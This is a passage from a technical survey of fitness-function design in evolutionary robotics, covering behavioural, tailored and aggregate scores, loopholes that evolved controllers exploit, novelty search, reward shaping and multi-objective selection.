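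The controllers learned something their designers had not specified, but it was a better way to carry out the designers' plan. Floreano and Mondada concede that such a robot can hardly be called autonomous, because its behaviour is "dictated by the experimenter". They see little difference between engineering a fitness function like this one and tuning the objective in supervised learning, where the designer supplies the correct outputs.

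### Jakobi's four situations

In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi went further in prescribing behaviour. The robot, which had eight legs and sixteen motors, was supposed to wander, turn away from objects its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers. Jakobi split the task into four situations and wrote a score for each, using the speeds of the robot's left side (vl) and right side (vr).

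| Situation | Score at each step |
|---|---|
| Nothing in range | vl + vr |
| Object on the right | vr − vl |
| Object on the left | vl − vr |
| Bumper hit | −vl − vr |

With an object on the right, the robot scores best if its right side moves forwards and its left side backwards, which turns it left, away from the object. Nelson and colleagues mistakenly swap these two cases, so their version would reward turning towards the obstacle. They also leave out two small penalties that Jakobi subtracted, one when the robot was unstable and one when its belly touched the ground.

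The simulation contained no obstacles. Jakobi set the sensor readings by hand, so, as with training data, nothing the robot did affected what it sensed next. Each situation lasted five simulated seconds, and the score depended on how the robot moved. The four situations came in random order, and the network was not reset between them. In the bumper case the signal lasted only one second, so a controller could earn the full score only if it kept reversing after the signal had stopped.

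Reliable controllers evolved in almost every run, after about 3,500 generations. This took 14 hours on a workstation, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 11 weeks. Jakobi reports that the real robot then walked, turned and backed away as intended, but gives no measurements of its movements because the legs had no position sensors.

Nelson and colleagues object that the system had only been programmed "in a roundabout way" to reproduce a known solution. This is fair for the turning, because the table is almost a control program, and a person could have written one from it in a few minutes.

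The objection is weaker for walking. None of the four scores specifies which leg should move when, and coordinating sixteen motors is much harder than deciding which way to turn. But Jakobi supplied knowledge about walking in other ways. Every leg had a copy of the same small network, linked to the opposite and neighbouring legs, which left only 177 numbers to evolve. The simulation also made a leg affect the robot's speed less the higher it was off the ground, so controllers gained by lifting legs that were moving the wrong way.

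The instability penalty, one piece of this knowledge, turned out to be unnecessary. Because of a programming error, some early runs applied it more or less at random, but their controllers still performed the task on the real robot. Although this was not a planned comparison, it suggests that the other parts of the set-up were enough to produce stable walking.

The four situations also omit the case where objects are on both sides at once. Jakobi considered this rare enough in simple environments to ignore. But in a narrow corridor like the Khepera's, the robot would normally have walls on both sides, and evolution would have had no guidance on how it should act there.

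### Rewarding the wrong behaviour on paper

Ziegler and Banzhaf (2001), in *Evolving Control Metabolisms for a Robot*, controlled a small robot with simulated chemical reactions. Nelson and colleagues give their score for moving around without hitting obstacles as

f = |vl − vr|

where lower is better. A robot that stands still has the best possible score. So does one that drives into a wall with both wheels at the same speed. Steering around an obstacle makes the wheel speeds differ, so avoiding a collision actually makes the score worse.

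Yet successful controllers evolved over 160 generations, and the best of them then ran on a real Khepera in a small maze. Something besides this term must have kept the robots moving and away from the walls, perhaps a minimum speed, a rule that ended trials after a collision, or another term that the summary leaves out. Nelson and colleagues do not explain it, and they warn that they have simplified some of the formulas they survey. The one-term formula is therefore poor evidence that evolution can produce successful controllers with so little guidance.

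They also describe a 1999 experiment in which Liu and others evolved a robot to push objects out of an arena, like a sumo wrestler. Its score was the sum of the number of active proximity sensors, the number of arms touching the object and the number of arms pressing on its sides. This sum doesn't measure whether the object moves. A robot that grips a box and stays still gets as many points at each step as one that pushes the box towards the edge. It may even finish with more, since a robot that has pushed its box out of the arena could lose contact with it.

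The robot did learn to push. One likely reason is that evolution assembled its controllers from ready-made actions such as "more forward" and "left-hand turn". A robot that keeps carrying out such actions while in contact with an object will tend to push it. If that is the explanation, the score led the robot to stay in contact with the box, but the pushing came from the set of actions. With a "stop" action added, the same score might well have produced a robot that stayed against the box without moving it.

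### Rewarding the flock or its members

Rules that work well when programmed directly can still work badly as a fitness function. In the 1980s Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock if each one follows three rules: move towards the centre of its neighbours (cohesion), avoid collisions (separation), and match its neighbours' heading (alignment). An obvious way to evolve flocking robots is to reward each robot for following these rules.

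Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (2019), tried this with simulated two-wheeled robots that could sense each other up to 25 cm away. They tested each controller in swarms of 5, 8, 11 and 16, with every robot in a swarm running the same network. The score was the sum of a term for each of the three rules and a fourth for moving away from the start. Without the fourth term, the robots had flocked around their starting positions.

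Ramos and colleagues ran evolution 30 times for 6,000 generations and tested the best controller in 400 new trials. The robots flocked, but only with their immediate neighbours, and the swarm split into two in almost half of the trials. The researchers then tried lower weights for cohesion and for alignment, including zero, but the swarms still broke up, so the problem was not just a poor balance between these two terms.

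Next, they replaced the neighbour-based terms with measures of the whole swarm. The new cohesion term was 1 divided by the number of separate groups, and the new alignment term measured how closely the headings of all the robots agreed. If 16 robots split into two flocks of eight heading in opposite directions, every robot is still perfectly aligned with its neighbours, so the old alignment term is 1. The new alignment term is 0 because the two flocks' headings cancel out, and the new cohesion term is 0.5 because there are two groups.

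In a third version, they kept the group-level cohesion term but removed alignment from the score.

| What the score rewarded | Groups at the end (average) | Alignment of the whole swarm (maximum 1) | Share of robots in the main group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's conformity to the rules | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cohesion and alignment of the whole swarm | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cohesion of the whole swarm, no alignment | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

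Robots rewarded with group-level scores usually stayed together as one flock. The comparison favours these scores somewhat, because Ramos and colleagues used the number of groups and the overall alignment both to reward the robots and to judge the results. This bias does not affect the alignment result for the third version, which did not reward alignment, yet its robots ended up better aligned as a swarm than those rewarded for matching their neighbours. Ramos and colleagues explain that a moving group stays together most easily if its members turn together, so rewarding cohesion also promotes alignment.

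The robots in both group-level versions also developed a behaviour that nobody had specified. They drove in small circles near the start for about 30 seconds, until the scattered robots had found each other, and then set off.

Alignment may not have needed a reward, but the designers still helped it evolve by giving every robot a sensor that compared its own heading with the average heading of its neighbours. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether alignment would have evolved in robots that had to infer each other's headings. It also gives only limited support to behavioural functions as a class, because the fitness function improved by becoming less behavioural. It counted groups, which is a measure of achievement if the task is to travel as a single group.

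### Early guidance and its price

The best argument for behavioural functions is that they let selection begin in the first generation. Two random networks will almost never turn the wheels in exactly the same way, so their corridor scores differ and selection can favour the higher-scoring one. A score for completed laps would probably have been zero for the whole first population.

A second advantage is that behavioural terms are often internal in the sense of Fitness Space. Floreano and Mondada chose internal terms so that a robot could measure its own performance in any environment.

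Adding terms does not always provide more guidance, though. Floreano and Urzelai warn that the designer has to weight each additional term and combine it with the others, and that many terms can create dead ends in the search or bring back the bootstrap problem. Extra terms can also be unnecessary. Gomi and Ide evolved efficient gaits on a legged robot within fifty generations using a product of four measures: strides taken, motor current, balance and belly contact. But Nelson and colleagues point out that other researchers evolved similar gaits with aggregate scores.

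The main drawback of behavioural functions is that evolution optimises the designer's strategy instead of the task. This does no harm when the two are the same. Banzhaf and others, for example, evolved wall following by rewarding a robot for driving fast while keeping two side sensors near fixed values, which is nearly all that following a wall involves. Nelson and colleagues conclude that for complex tasks, behavioural functions mostly refine strategies that people have already designed.

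A better strategy that the designer did not think of may score worse. Following the walls closely can be a good way to explore a building with many rooms, but under the corridor score a robot that did so would have high sensor readings all the time. With s at 0.7, it would lose 70% of its score at every step, and selection would favour a robot that circled in the middle of the first room.

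## Giving credit for partial success: tailored fitness functions

A tailored fitness function gives a robot credit for doing part of its task. If the task is to reach a lamp, the robot might score one point for arriving, a fraction of a point for covering some of the distance, and a small bonus for time spent facing it. The credit for distance avoids the bootstrap problem, because some random controllers will finish closer to the lamp than others even if none of them reaches it.

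But giving credit for being closer to the lamp relies on the assumption that the direct route is clear. Suppose the lamp is 2 metres from the start, just behind a wall, and the route round the wall is 5 metres long. One robot drives straight ahead and stops at the wall, 0.3 metres from the lamp. Another gets halfway along the route round the wall, where it is still 2.2 metres from the lamp. If the credit is the share of the original distance that the robot has removed, the robot at the wall earns 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. The robot halfway along the route earns 1 − 2.2/2 = −0.1, less than the 0 it would have earned by staying put. Nelson and colleagues warn that the bonus for facing the lamp relies on a similar assumption, since the best approach in a complex environment may require the robot to turn away.

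The designer could measure distance along the shortest open route instead. The robot at the wall would then have 6.7 metres to go and the other robot only 2.5. But this requires a map of the room, so it puts more prior knowledge into the score.

### A crash that beats a safe approach

In 1996 Hoffmann and Pfister evolved a controller that had to drive a vehicle to a goal without hitting anything. The controller was a set of fuzzy rules, which are if–then rules that work with graded terms such as "near" and "far". A trial ended when the vehicle crashed, arrived or ran out of time. As Nelson and colleagues give it, the score had two cases:

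- after a crash, F = t / tmax
- without a crash, F = 1 − d / d₀

where t is the time of the crash, tmax is the longest possible trial, d is the remaining distance to the goal, and d₀ is the distance at the start.

| What the vehicle does | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1.00 |
| Wanders about and crashes at 99% of the time | 0.99 |
| Safely covers 80% of the distance | 0.80 |
| Heads for the goal and crashes just short of it at 40% of the time | 0.40 |
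| Circles safely and ends where it started | 0.00 |

The formula ranks the best controller correctly, because reaching the goal earns the highest score. But it misranks the weaker controllers, where most of the selection has to happen. The aimless vehicle that crashes late outscores the one that got most of the way to the goal. The circling vehicle scores zero, but it would score almost one if it hit a wall in the last moments of the trial. A population could therefore raise its scores for many generations by delaying its crashes.

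After 30 generations, the controllers reached the goal without a collision in about half of the trials. Nelson and colleagues note that similar experiments did better, and suggest that evolution may have stopped too early. Another possible explanation is that the formula barely penalizes a late crash. We can't tell which explanation is right from the success rate alone.

The two equations may also simplify the real score, as some formulas in the survey do. Hoffmann and Pfister describe a closely related experiment in *A New Learning Method for the Design of Hierarchical Fuzzy Controllers* and explain its score in words. A controller scored well if the vehicle reached the goal without a collision, and shorter paths counted in its favour. That description doesn't favour a late crash over a safe near miss. The table therefore shows what the equations would reward, which may differ from how the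 1996 vehicles were scored.

In the related experiment, Hoffmann and Pfister tested every controller in the same set of rooms, and the controllers tended to learn the geometry of those rooms. They performed well there but poorly when obstacles and goals were in new positions. Changing the rooms every few generations partly solved this, and noise in the simulated sensors also made the controllers more robust.

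Hoffmann, in *Soft Computing Techniques for the Design of Mobile Robot Behaviours*, later guarded against a loophole of the same kind in a wall-following task. The obvious score, the time until a collision, would reward a robot for turning on the spot. Hoffmann multiplied that time by the straight-line distance between the robot's starting point and the place where it crashed, so a robot that never left the start scored zero. This suited the training corridors, which led to an exit, but in Floreano and Mondada's looping corridor a robot that had just completed a perfect lap would also score zero.

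An obvious repair for the goal-reaching score is to put the outcomes into separate bands, but the population might well learn to stand still. Reaching the goal could earn 1, finishing safely short of it could earn between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on distance, and crashing could earn up to 0.5 depending on time. The vehicle that safely covers 80% of the distance now gets 0.82, and the one that crashes late gets 0.495. But a vehicle that never moves gets 0.5, more than any vehicle that crashes, and in early generations nearly everything that moves hits something.

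### Deception in a maze

A population that learned to stand still would be an example of deception, because each increase in score would take it further from a controller that can drive to the goal. Lehman and Stanley gave the best-known demonstration, using a simulated robot in two mazes, one of medium difficulty and one hard. The robot had to reach a distant goal, and its score depended on how close to the goal it finished. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal. A controller that drove into one scored well, and most small changes to it lowered the score.

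They compared this score with novelty search, which selects controllers for behaviour that evolution has not produced before and ignores the goal:

1. Each controller drives the robot for one trial, and the computer records where the robot finishes.
2. The computer compares that end point with those of the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier ones.
3. It calculates the controller's novelty as the average distance to the k nearest of these end points:

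   N = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, xᵢ)

   where x is the controller's own end point and x₁ to xₖ are its nearest neighbours.
4. It copies the controllers with the highest novelty and changes them slightly.
5. The search stops when a robot happens to finish at the goal.

Suppose k is 3 and a robot finishes in a dead end where many others have finished. If its nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 4 cm away, its novelty is 3. A robot that finishes in a passage nobody has entered, 40, 45 and 50 cm from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 45, even if that passage leads away from the goal. As more robots finish in a dead end, finishing there earns less novelty, and selection favours controllers that finish elsewhere.

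In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) ran each method 40 times in each maze. In the medium maze, novelty search and selection on distance both succeeded every time, though selection on distance needed about three times as many trials on average. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and selection on distance in only 3. Selecting controllers at random succeeded in 4, so the distance score was no more useful there than no score.

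Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so we can't infer from these numbers how often ordinary robot tasks are like it. Distance can be a usable guide, as it was in the medium maze. But both mazes used the same formula, so a designer could not have known from the formula alone which result to expect.

### Choosing what counts as new

Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, object that novelty search relies on "a significant amount of prior knowledge", even though its score does not include the goal. Someone has to tell each robot where it is and where all the others finished. In Fitness Space terms, the end point is an external variable, which a real robot cannot measure by itself.

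Defining novelty by a robot's end point also builds in prior knowledge. The task in a maze is to reach a particular place, so robots that finish in many different places are likely to include one that finishes at the goal. If Lehman and Stanley had defined novelty by average wheel speed, a population could have kept producing new behaviour without leaving the first passage. The maze's outer walls also helped, because they limited where a robot could finish.

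*From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014) lists several other definitions that researchers have used for different tasks. Some are specific to an experiment, such as the final position of the robot or the final state of its surroundings. Others are more general, such as the robot's whole trajectory.

Delarboulas and colleagues tried to do without outside information by scoring the variety of a robot's own experience. They grouped similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into states, and computed the entropy

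H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the trial that the robot spends in state i. A robot that stands still stays in one state and scores zero. One that divides its time equally among four states scores log 4, or about 1.39.

A robot can also game this score, because it gets the same credit for four states whether it finds them in four different rooms or by moving back and forth in one corner. Delarboulas and colleagues acknowledge that "dancing in front of a wall or in a corner" could score well, so they also tried a version in which offspring inherit their ancestors' record of states and earn more for new or rare ones.

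They compared the scores in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, with 11 runs of each, and measured how thoroughly the robots covered the floor. In the medium maze, the 100 best controllers from novelty search visited 21% of the squares at least ten times, against 13% for the entropy score. When they counted every controller evolution produced, the entropy score came out ahead. Floreano and Mondada's corridor score, included as a baseline, also beat novelty search by that measure.

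Covering the floor is a different task from reaching a goal, so this comparison doesn't show that rewarding entropy would have solved the hard maze. The entropy score also relies on prior knowledge. The designer decides how similar two readings must be to count as one state, and chooses sensors and surroundings that produce varied enough readings. In the middle of an empty floor, every controller gets the same readings, so the bootstrap problem returns.

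The objection is still right that novelty search contains prior knowledge. But a novelty score relies only on the assumption that position matters. In a maze, that is much safer than the stronger assumption behind a distance score, that one direction is better than the others.

### Goal refiners and process helpers

Distance credit and novelty are meant to help evolution find a controller the designer already wanted, but other additions to a score change what the designer is asking for. *Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) uses this difference to classify the ways researchers influence selection. Goal refiners change the definition of a good solution, while process helpers are meant to make the search more efficient without changing the best solution.

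They also separate task-specific additions, which draw on knowledge of how to solve the task, from task-agnostic ones, which don't. A preference for controllers that work as well on a real robot as in simulation is a task-agnostic goal refiner, since it adds a requirement that could apply to any task. Rewarding varied behaviour alongside success is a task-agnostic process helper, although the choice of what to compare can bring in task knowledge, as in novelty search.

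Credit for getting closer to a lamp is normally a task-specific process helper. Hoffmann and Pfister's preference for short paths is a goal refiner, because it scores some successful controllers higher than others.

Doncieux defines both categories by what the addition is meant to do. A designer can therefore add something as a process helper and find that it has changed the goal. One way to check is to ask whether the controller that would score highest with the addition would also score highest without it.

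A process helper that works as intended does not correct a goal that was too narrow. In one of Doncieux's examples, a simulated robot has to collect balls and put them in a basket. Selection used the number of balls collected and how much a controller's behaviour differed from that of the others. After seeing the result when only the walls of the arena changed, Doncieux remarked that the robot "doesn't understand what it is doing". Varied behaviour helps evolution find a controller that collects balls in the training arena, but requiring the controller to work in other arenas too is an addition to the goal, which calls for a goal refiner.

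### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out exactly when extra credit can be added without changing the goal. The standard cautionary example is from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

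If the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of approach earns one point, a bicycle that rides straight there earns 1,000 points. A bicycle that circles, getting 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away on each lap, earns 40 points a lap and passes 1,000 points on lap 26. If each metre of retreat also subtracted a point, each lap would earn nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. They considered a bonus of the form

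F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding such a bonus to the reward never changes which way of acting is best. For any other form of bonus, there are tasks in which it does.

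With γ at 1 and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, the bonus is the number of metres gained at each step, with losses deducted. Over three steps it adds up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The intermediate potentials cancel, so a detour or a circle cannot add to the total. With discounting, the total over an episode of T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). To guarantee that the bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged in episodes that end, the designer sets the final potential to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began.

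A reinforcement learner can still benefit because it receives the bonus at each step and can learn immediately that a particular turn was good. Evolution, as described so far, compares only the totals of whole trials. If every controller starts from the same place, they all receive the same total bonus of −Φ(s₀), so the bonus doesn't change their ranking or guide selection. If they start from different places, their total bonuses differ only because of the starting points, which adds noise.

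The safe case of Hoffmann and Pfister's score shows what evolution needs instead. Take −d/d₀ as the potential and γ as 1, but leave the final potential as it is. The bonus over the whole trial is then

−d/d₀ − (−1) = 1 − d/d₀

which is exactly their score for a vehicle that doesn't crash. All of the guidance comes from the final potential, which is the part that the theorem's guarantee requires the designer to remove.

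Quinn and others seem to have used a different way to stop robots from earning credit twice for the same progress. They evolved controllers for three robots that had to travel in formation, and their score compared the team's current distance with its best distance so far in the trial. If a team earns credit only when it beats its own best, it gains nothing by moving back and forth. Nelson and colleagues report that all 100 of these evolutionary runs eventually produced a controller that could do the task. The score also included a collision penalty and a measure of how spread out the robots were, so we can't attribute this success to the distance term alone.

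### When partial credit keeps the goal intact

Partial credit helps evolution only if it changes the ranking of controllers. The change doesn't harm the goal if it reorders only the failures, so that every success still outranks every failure.

Schultz and others used a simple score of this kind to evolve a robot shepherd that had to drive another robot into a goal area. The shepherd earned 100% for getting its "sheep" into the area, a fixed smaller percentage for getting it within a set distance, and nothing otherwise. On real robots, the best controller succeeded in 67% of tests.

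The condition is harder to meet when the score is a sum or average over several trials. Suppose a near miss scores 60% of a full success. A shepherd that always gets the sheep close to the area but never into it averages 60%. Another that succeeds in half of the trials and gets nowhere in the rest averages 50%, so selection favors the shepherd that never succeeds.

A score by Keymeulen and others makes it possible to work out how small the partial credit has to be. Their robot had to find a target from 64 starting positions, and each controller's score was the sum over 64 trials of

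B + c₁(1 − d/dmax) + c₂(1 − t/tmax)

where B is 1 if the robot found the target and 0 if it didn't, d is the distance remaining, t is the time it took, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. Leave the time term out for a moment. A controller that finds the target once and makes no progress in the other 63 trials earns 1 + c₁. One that always stops just short of the target earns almost 64c₁. The controller with the single success is sure to win only if c₁ is no more than 1/63, or about 0.016.

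Such a small weight can still guide selection in the first generations, when no controller finds the target and scores differ only in partial credit. But a designer may not want a single success to outscore any amount of partial credit, because a controller that reliably stops just short of the target may be a better parent than one that found it once by luck. Some designers avoid this conflict by using partial credit only in the first stage of training.

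A formula can also violate the condition without any averaging. Ishiguro and others evolved a Khepera that had to push a peg to a light. Nelson and colleagues give the score as

F = c(1 − d_f/d₀)²

where d₀ and d_f are the peg's distances from the light at the start and the end. Delivering the peg to the light makes d_f zero and earns c. But squaring removes the minus sign, so pushing the peg to twice its original distance earns c as well, and pushing it further away earns even more. The best controllers nevertheless delivered the peg in 92% of trials with noisy motors. Perhaps the arena was too small for the peg to get that far away, or the original score excluded negative values before squaring them.

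A fitness function that keeps the goal intact may still fail to lead evolution to it. In the hard maze, a robot at the goal had the best possible distance score, so every success outranked every failure, but selection on distance still failed in 37 of 40 runs. The theorem and the ranking condition concern which controller is best. They don't cover deception, which depends on whether small improvements in score can lead evolution to that controller.

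### Weighting several terms

A tailored score often combines several measures, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each. Simões and Barone evolved obstacle avoidance in a group of six real robots. A robot gained 10 points for each second of forward movement. It lost 30 points whenever it gave a forward command that lasted less than 15 seconds, and 10 points for a collision while driving forward.

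Each of these rules is sensible, but together they can favour hitting a wall. A robot that starts 14 seconds away from a wall earns 140 points for driving up to it. If it turns just in time, it loses 30 for ending the command early and keeps 110. If it keeps the command going for the full 15 seconds and hits the wall, it loses only 10 and keeps 130. A collision penalty of 50 would remove this incentive, but it would also give robots that could not yet steer more reason to stand still. Nelson and colleagues report that the robots learned to maximise the score within 200 generations, but this does not show how well they avoided walls.

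In an experiment on maze exploration, Nelson and others used

F = c₁ × d_net + c₂ × d_max + c₃ × L − c₄ × B

where d_net is the distance between the robot's start and finish, d_max is the furthest it got from the start, L is the length of its path, and B is 1 if it became permanently stuck. Suppose one robot drives 20 metres in circles, never gets more than half a metre away, and finishes where it began. Another drives 6 metres through the maze and finishes 4 metres from the start, its furthest point. With all the weights at 1, the circling robot wins by 20.5 to 14. If the weight on path length is 0.1, the explorer wins by 8.6 to 2.5.

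The robot had only five on/off touch sensors, so a good controller had to remember what it had touched. Effective controllers took about 3,000 generations to evolve. The path-length term probably helped early on, because it gave some credit to a robot that moved, even in circles. But before seeing what evolution would produce, the designer had to choose weights that rewarded movement without making it worth more than exploration.

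### Keeping the measures separate

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, argue that designers often don't need to choose these weights in advance. Evolving a robot usually involves several objectives, such as moving fast and avoiding obstacles. With a single score, the designer must decide the trade-off between them beforehand, whereas multi-objective selection keeps a separate score for each.

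It compares controllers by dominance. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose three controllers have these scores:

| Controller | Progress towards the goal | Distance kept from walls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

C is worse than B on both measures, so B dominates C and would beat it under any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. They tie in a weighted sum with equal weights, and a slight change in the weights decides which one wins. Multi-objective selection keeps both. Over many generations it builds up a set of controllers with different compromises, which approximates the Pareto front, and the designer chooses among them at the end.

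According to Trianni and López-Ibáñez, a population that keeps several compromises is also less likely to settle too early on a mediocre one, and an additional objective can solve the bootstrap problem by letting selection distinguish between controllers before any of them succeeds at the task. They report demonstrations with a single robot in a maze, a flocking swarm, and a group task that requires collaboration.

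Doncieux adds process helpers as separate objectives in the same way. A ball-collecting robot that has collected nothing yet can survive because its behaviour is unusual, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many balls unusual behaviour is worth. Useful partial credit has to change which failures evolution copies, and this method does so without letting anything else inflate the ball count.

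The designer still has to choose what to measure, and making a bad measure a separate objective doesn't fix it. If one objective is the distance kept from walls, a robot that stays in the middle of the room can have the best possible value, and no controller that comes closer to a wall will dominate it. With more objectives, there are more ways for a useless controller to remain undominated, and such controllers take up places in the population. They need not affect the final choice, though. Trianni and López-Ibáñez point out that if the designer has a single score for the task that was too hard to evolve with, the designer can still use it to pick the winner from the final set.

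## Scoring only success: aggregate fitness functions

Suppose a robot has to find objects scattered around an arena and carry them to a nest. The designer can count the objects at the nest when the trial ends, instead of weighing progress, speed and safety against each other. Nelson and colleagues use this count as their example of an aggregate fitness function. A robot that brings three objects to the nest scores three, whether it searched the arena in neat rows, followed the walls or pushed the objects along the floor without gripping them. If a task can only succeed or fail, like winning a game, the score is 1 or 0.

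Counting the objects at the nest only at the end prevents a robot from scoring the same object repeatedly. If the designer gave a point for every delivery, a robot could earn ten points by picking up one object and dropping it at the nest ten times. With a final count, that object earns one point. But the count is still a proxy, and a robot that delivered every object broken would get full marks.

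The case for aggregate functions is that they leave more for the controller to learn. Nelson and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, if two set-ups produce controllers for similar tasks, the one with the aggregate function has drawn more information from the environment. They hope aggregate selection could eventually produce controllers for tasks that people do not understand well enough to program.

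### Distance and speed

In 2004 Chernova and Veloso evolved gaits for the Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, scoring each gait only by its average speed. The best evolved gaits were 20% faster than the best hand-tuned ones. Although the score included nothing about legs, the controller already contained much of the knowledge of how to walk, because evolution only adjusted 12 numbers that described a gait.

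Other experiments put less prior knowledge into the fitness function. Earon and others put a six-legged robot on a treadmill, scored it on distance, and had working gaits after 23 generations of 30 controllers. Lipson and Pollack evolved robot bodies together with their controllers in simulation, again scoring only distance, and then built the resulting robots. Nobody could have written gaits for these robots beforehand because their shapes weren't known in advance.

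An aggregate score can also reward behavior that it does not measure directly. Zufferey and others evolved controllers for a small indoor blimp with a camera and scored them on the blimp's average speed. The controllers learned to avoid walls within 20 generations, presumably because a blimp pressed against a wall is not moving. Floreano and Mondada's corridor score, which measured wheel speed, needed a separate factor to reward wall avoidance.

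Aggregate fitness functions did not always produce controllers that succeeded. Augustsson and others scored a winged robot on the height it reached, and it learned to produce lift by flapping, but never enough to leave the ground.

Nelson and colleagues list ten experiments with aggregate scores. Nine involve moving or generating lift, and the tenth involves pushing a ball. Several of the robots had no sensors, so they could not react to their surroundings. In most of these tasks, a random controller has a fair chance of moving a little, and some move further than others, so selection can act on these differences in the first generation.

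### Switching on the lamp

The lamp-switching task that Floreano and Urzelai set their Khepera is harder, because the robot has to switch on a lamp and then move under it, but scores only for time under the lit lamp. A robot that waits under the dark lamp for the whole trial scores zero, and so does one that switches the lamp on but never reaches it. A robot that takes 200 of the 500 steps to switch the lamp on and reach it, then stays there, scores 300/500, or 0.6.

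Controllers earned points in two different ways. Among those whose connections changed during the trial, one of the best drove fairly directly to the switch, then changed its behaviour and headed for the lamp. It averaged 0.499 over ten tests from different starting points. One of the best with fixed connections drove in similar loops throughout. It was somewhat attracted to the switch and the lamp, and its loops took it over both areas. It averaged 0.302.

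The looping strategy depended on the geometry of the arena. When Floreano and Urzelai transferred controllers to the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels, one with changing connections still averaged 0.322, but one with fixed connections averaged only 0.071. A fitness function that scores only success rewards a strategy even if it works only in the training arena.

Nelson and colleagues class this score as tailored, although they say it uses only limited prior knowledge. They do not explain why, but their definitions suggest a reason. If the task is to switch on the lamp and reach it, an aggregate score would record only whether the robot did both. Counting the time under the lamp also rewards arriving early and staying, so it measures a degree of completion.

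The boundary is not very firm, though. Nelson and colleagues count other timed scores as aggregate, including one based on how long a predator robot takes to catch its prey. And if the task is to spend as long as possible under the lit lamp, the number of steps spent there is the final quantity achieved.

### A signal that nobody rewarded

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) used the same kind of score to study whether robots would start to communicate. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots about 7 cm across, had to find a patch of food in an arena one metre square. A robot could detect the food only when on top of it. Each robot could also switch a signal on or off, and its partner could sense the signal's direction and strength. The score was the share of a 60-second trial that each robot spent on the food, averaged over the two. It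 gave no credit for signalling or for approaching the partner.

Three runs reached almost the same score with three different strategies. In one, a robot signalled almost only when it was on the food, so its partner could drive towards the signal. In another, neither robot signalled and each searched alone. In the third, the robots signalled almost constantly while off the food and intermittently, like a beacon, while on it. Montes-Gonzalez then did three new runs with longer trials in an arena 1.5 metres square, and the same strategies appeared.

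| Strategy | Time signalling on food (small arena) | Time signalling off food (small arena) | Score, small arena | Score, large arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal marks the food | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| No signal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.387 |
| Beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.229 |

Signalling was no more common in the larger arena, but the choice of strategy now affected performance. Robots that marked the food each spent about 15 seconds longer on it than robots that searched alone, while robots that used the beacon did worse than those that did not signal.

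Montes-Gonzalez checked whether the signals carried information by retesting the small-arena controllers with each signal's direction scrambled. The score of the pair that marked the food fell from 0.588 to 0.353, while the silent pair's score hardly changed.

In another run, each robot had a compass that gave the direction and distance of the food. The score rose to 0.928, and signalling disappeared by generation 90. A bonus for signalling would have hidden this result by rewarding signals even when the robots' partners had nothing to learn from them. It would also have counted against robots that searched alone, although they did just as well in the small arena.

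Prior knowledge in the controller hurt performance. Montes-Gonzalez gave some robots ready-made reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles, and let evolution adjust how strongly each reflex competed with the network for control. These robots averaged 0.362, compared with 0.587 for robots controlled by the network alone. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, although both robots needed to be on the same patch. Evolution weakened this reflex in all three runs.

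There were too few runs to show how often each strategy would evolve, and Montes-Gonzalez has not yet tested the controllers on physical robots. The design also favoured communication in ways not included in the score. The receiver sensed where a signal came from, and both robots ran the same network and shared one score, which earlier research had found to help signalling evolve.

Evolution got started easily in this task because a random controller that keeps moving has a good chance of crossing the food. At top speed a robot covers about 7.5 metres in a trial, and the food patch is 20 cm wide. A straight path of that length would sweep a strip of 1.5 square metres, which is more than the whole floor. Real robots sweep less because they bounce off walls and cross their own paths.

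### When every controller scores zero

Things are different when success is rare. Suppose a random controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task in a trial, and each generation has 100 controllers with one trial each. The expected number of successes per generation is

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01

or one success per 100 generations. Until it comes, every controller scores zero and selection is a lottery. At the pace of Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, 100 such generations would take more than three days of continuous driving, and about 37% of runs would still not have had a single success. Even then, the winner may just have been lucky and fail in its next trial.

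This is the bootstrap problem. Complex tasks are especially prone to it because the chances of completing each step multiply. For example, a robot might have to find a peg, grip it, and carry it out of the arena. If a random controller has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the peg, a 1 in 20 chance of then gripping it, and a 1 in 25 chance of then carrying it out, its chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 10,000.

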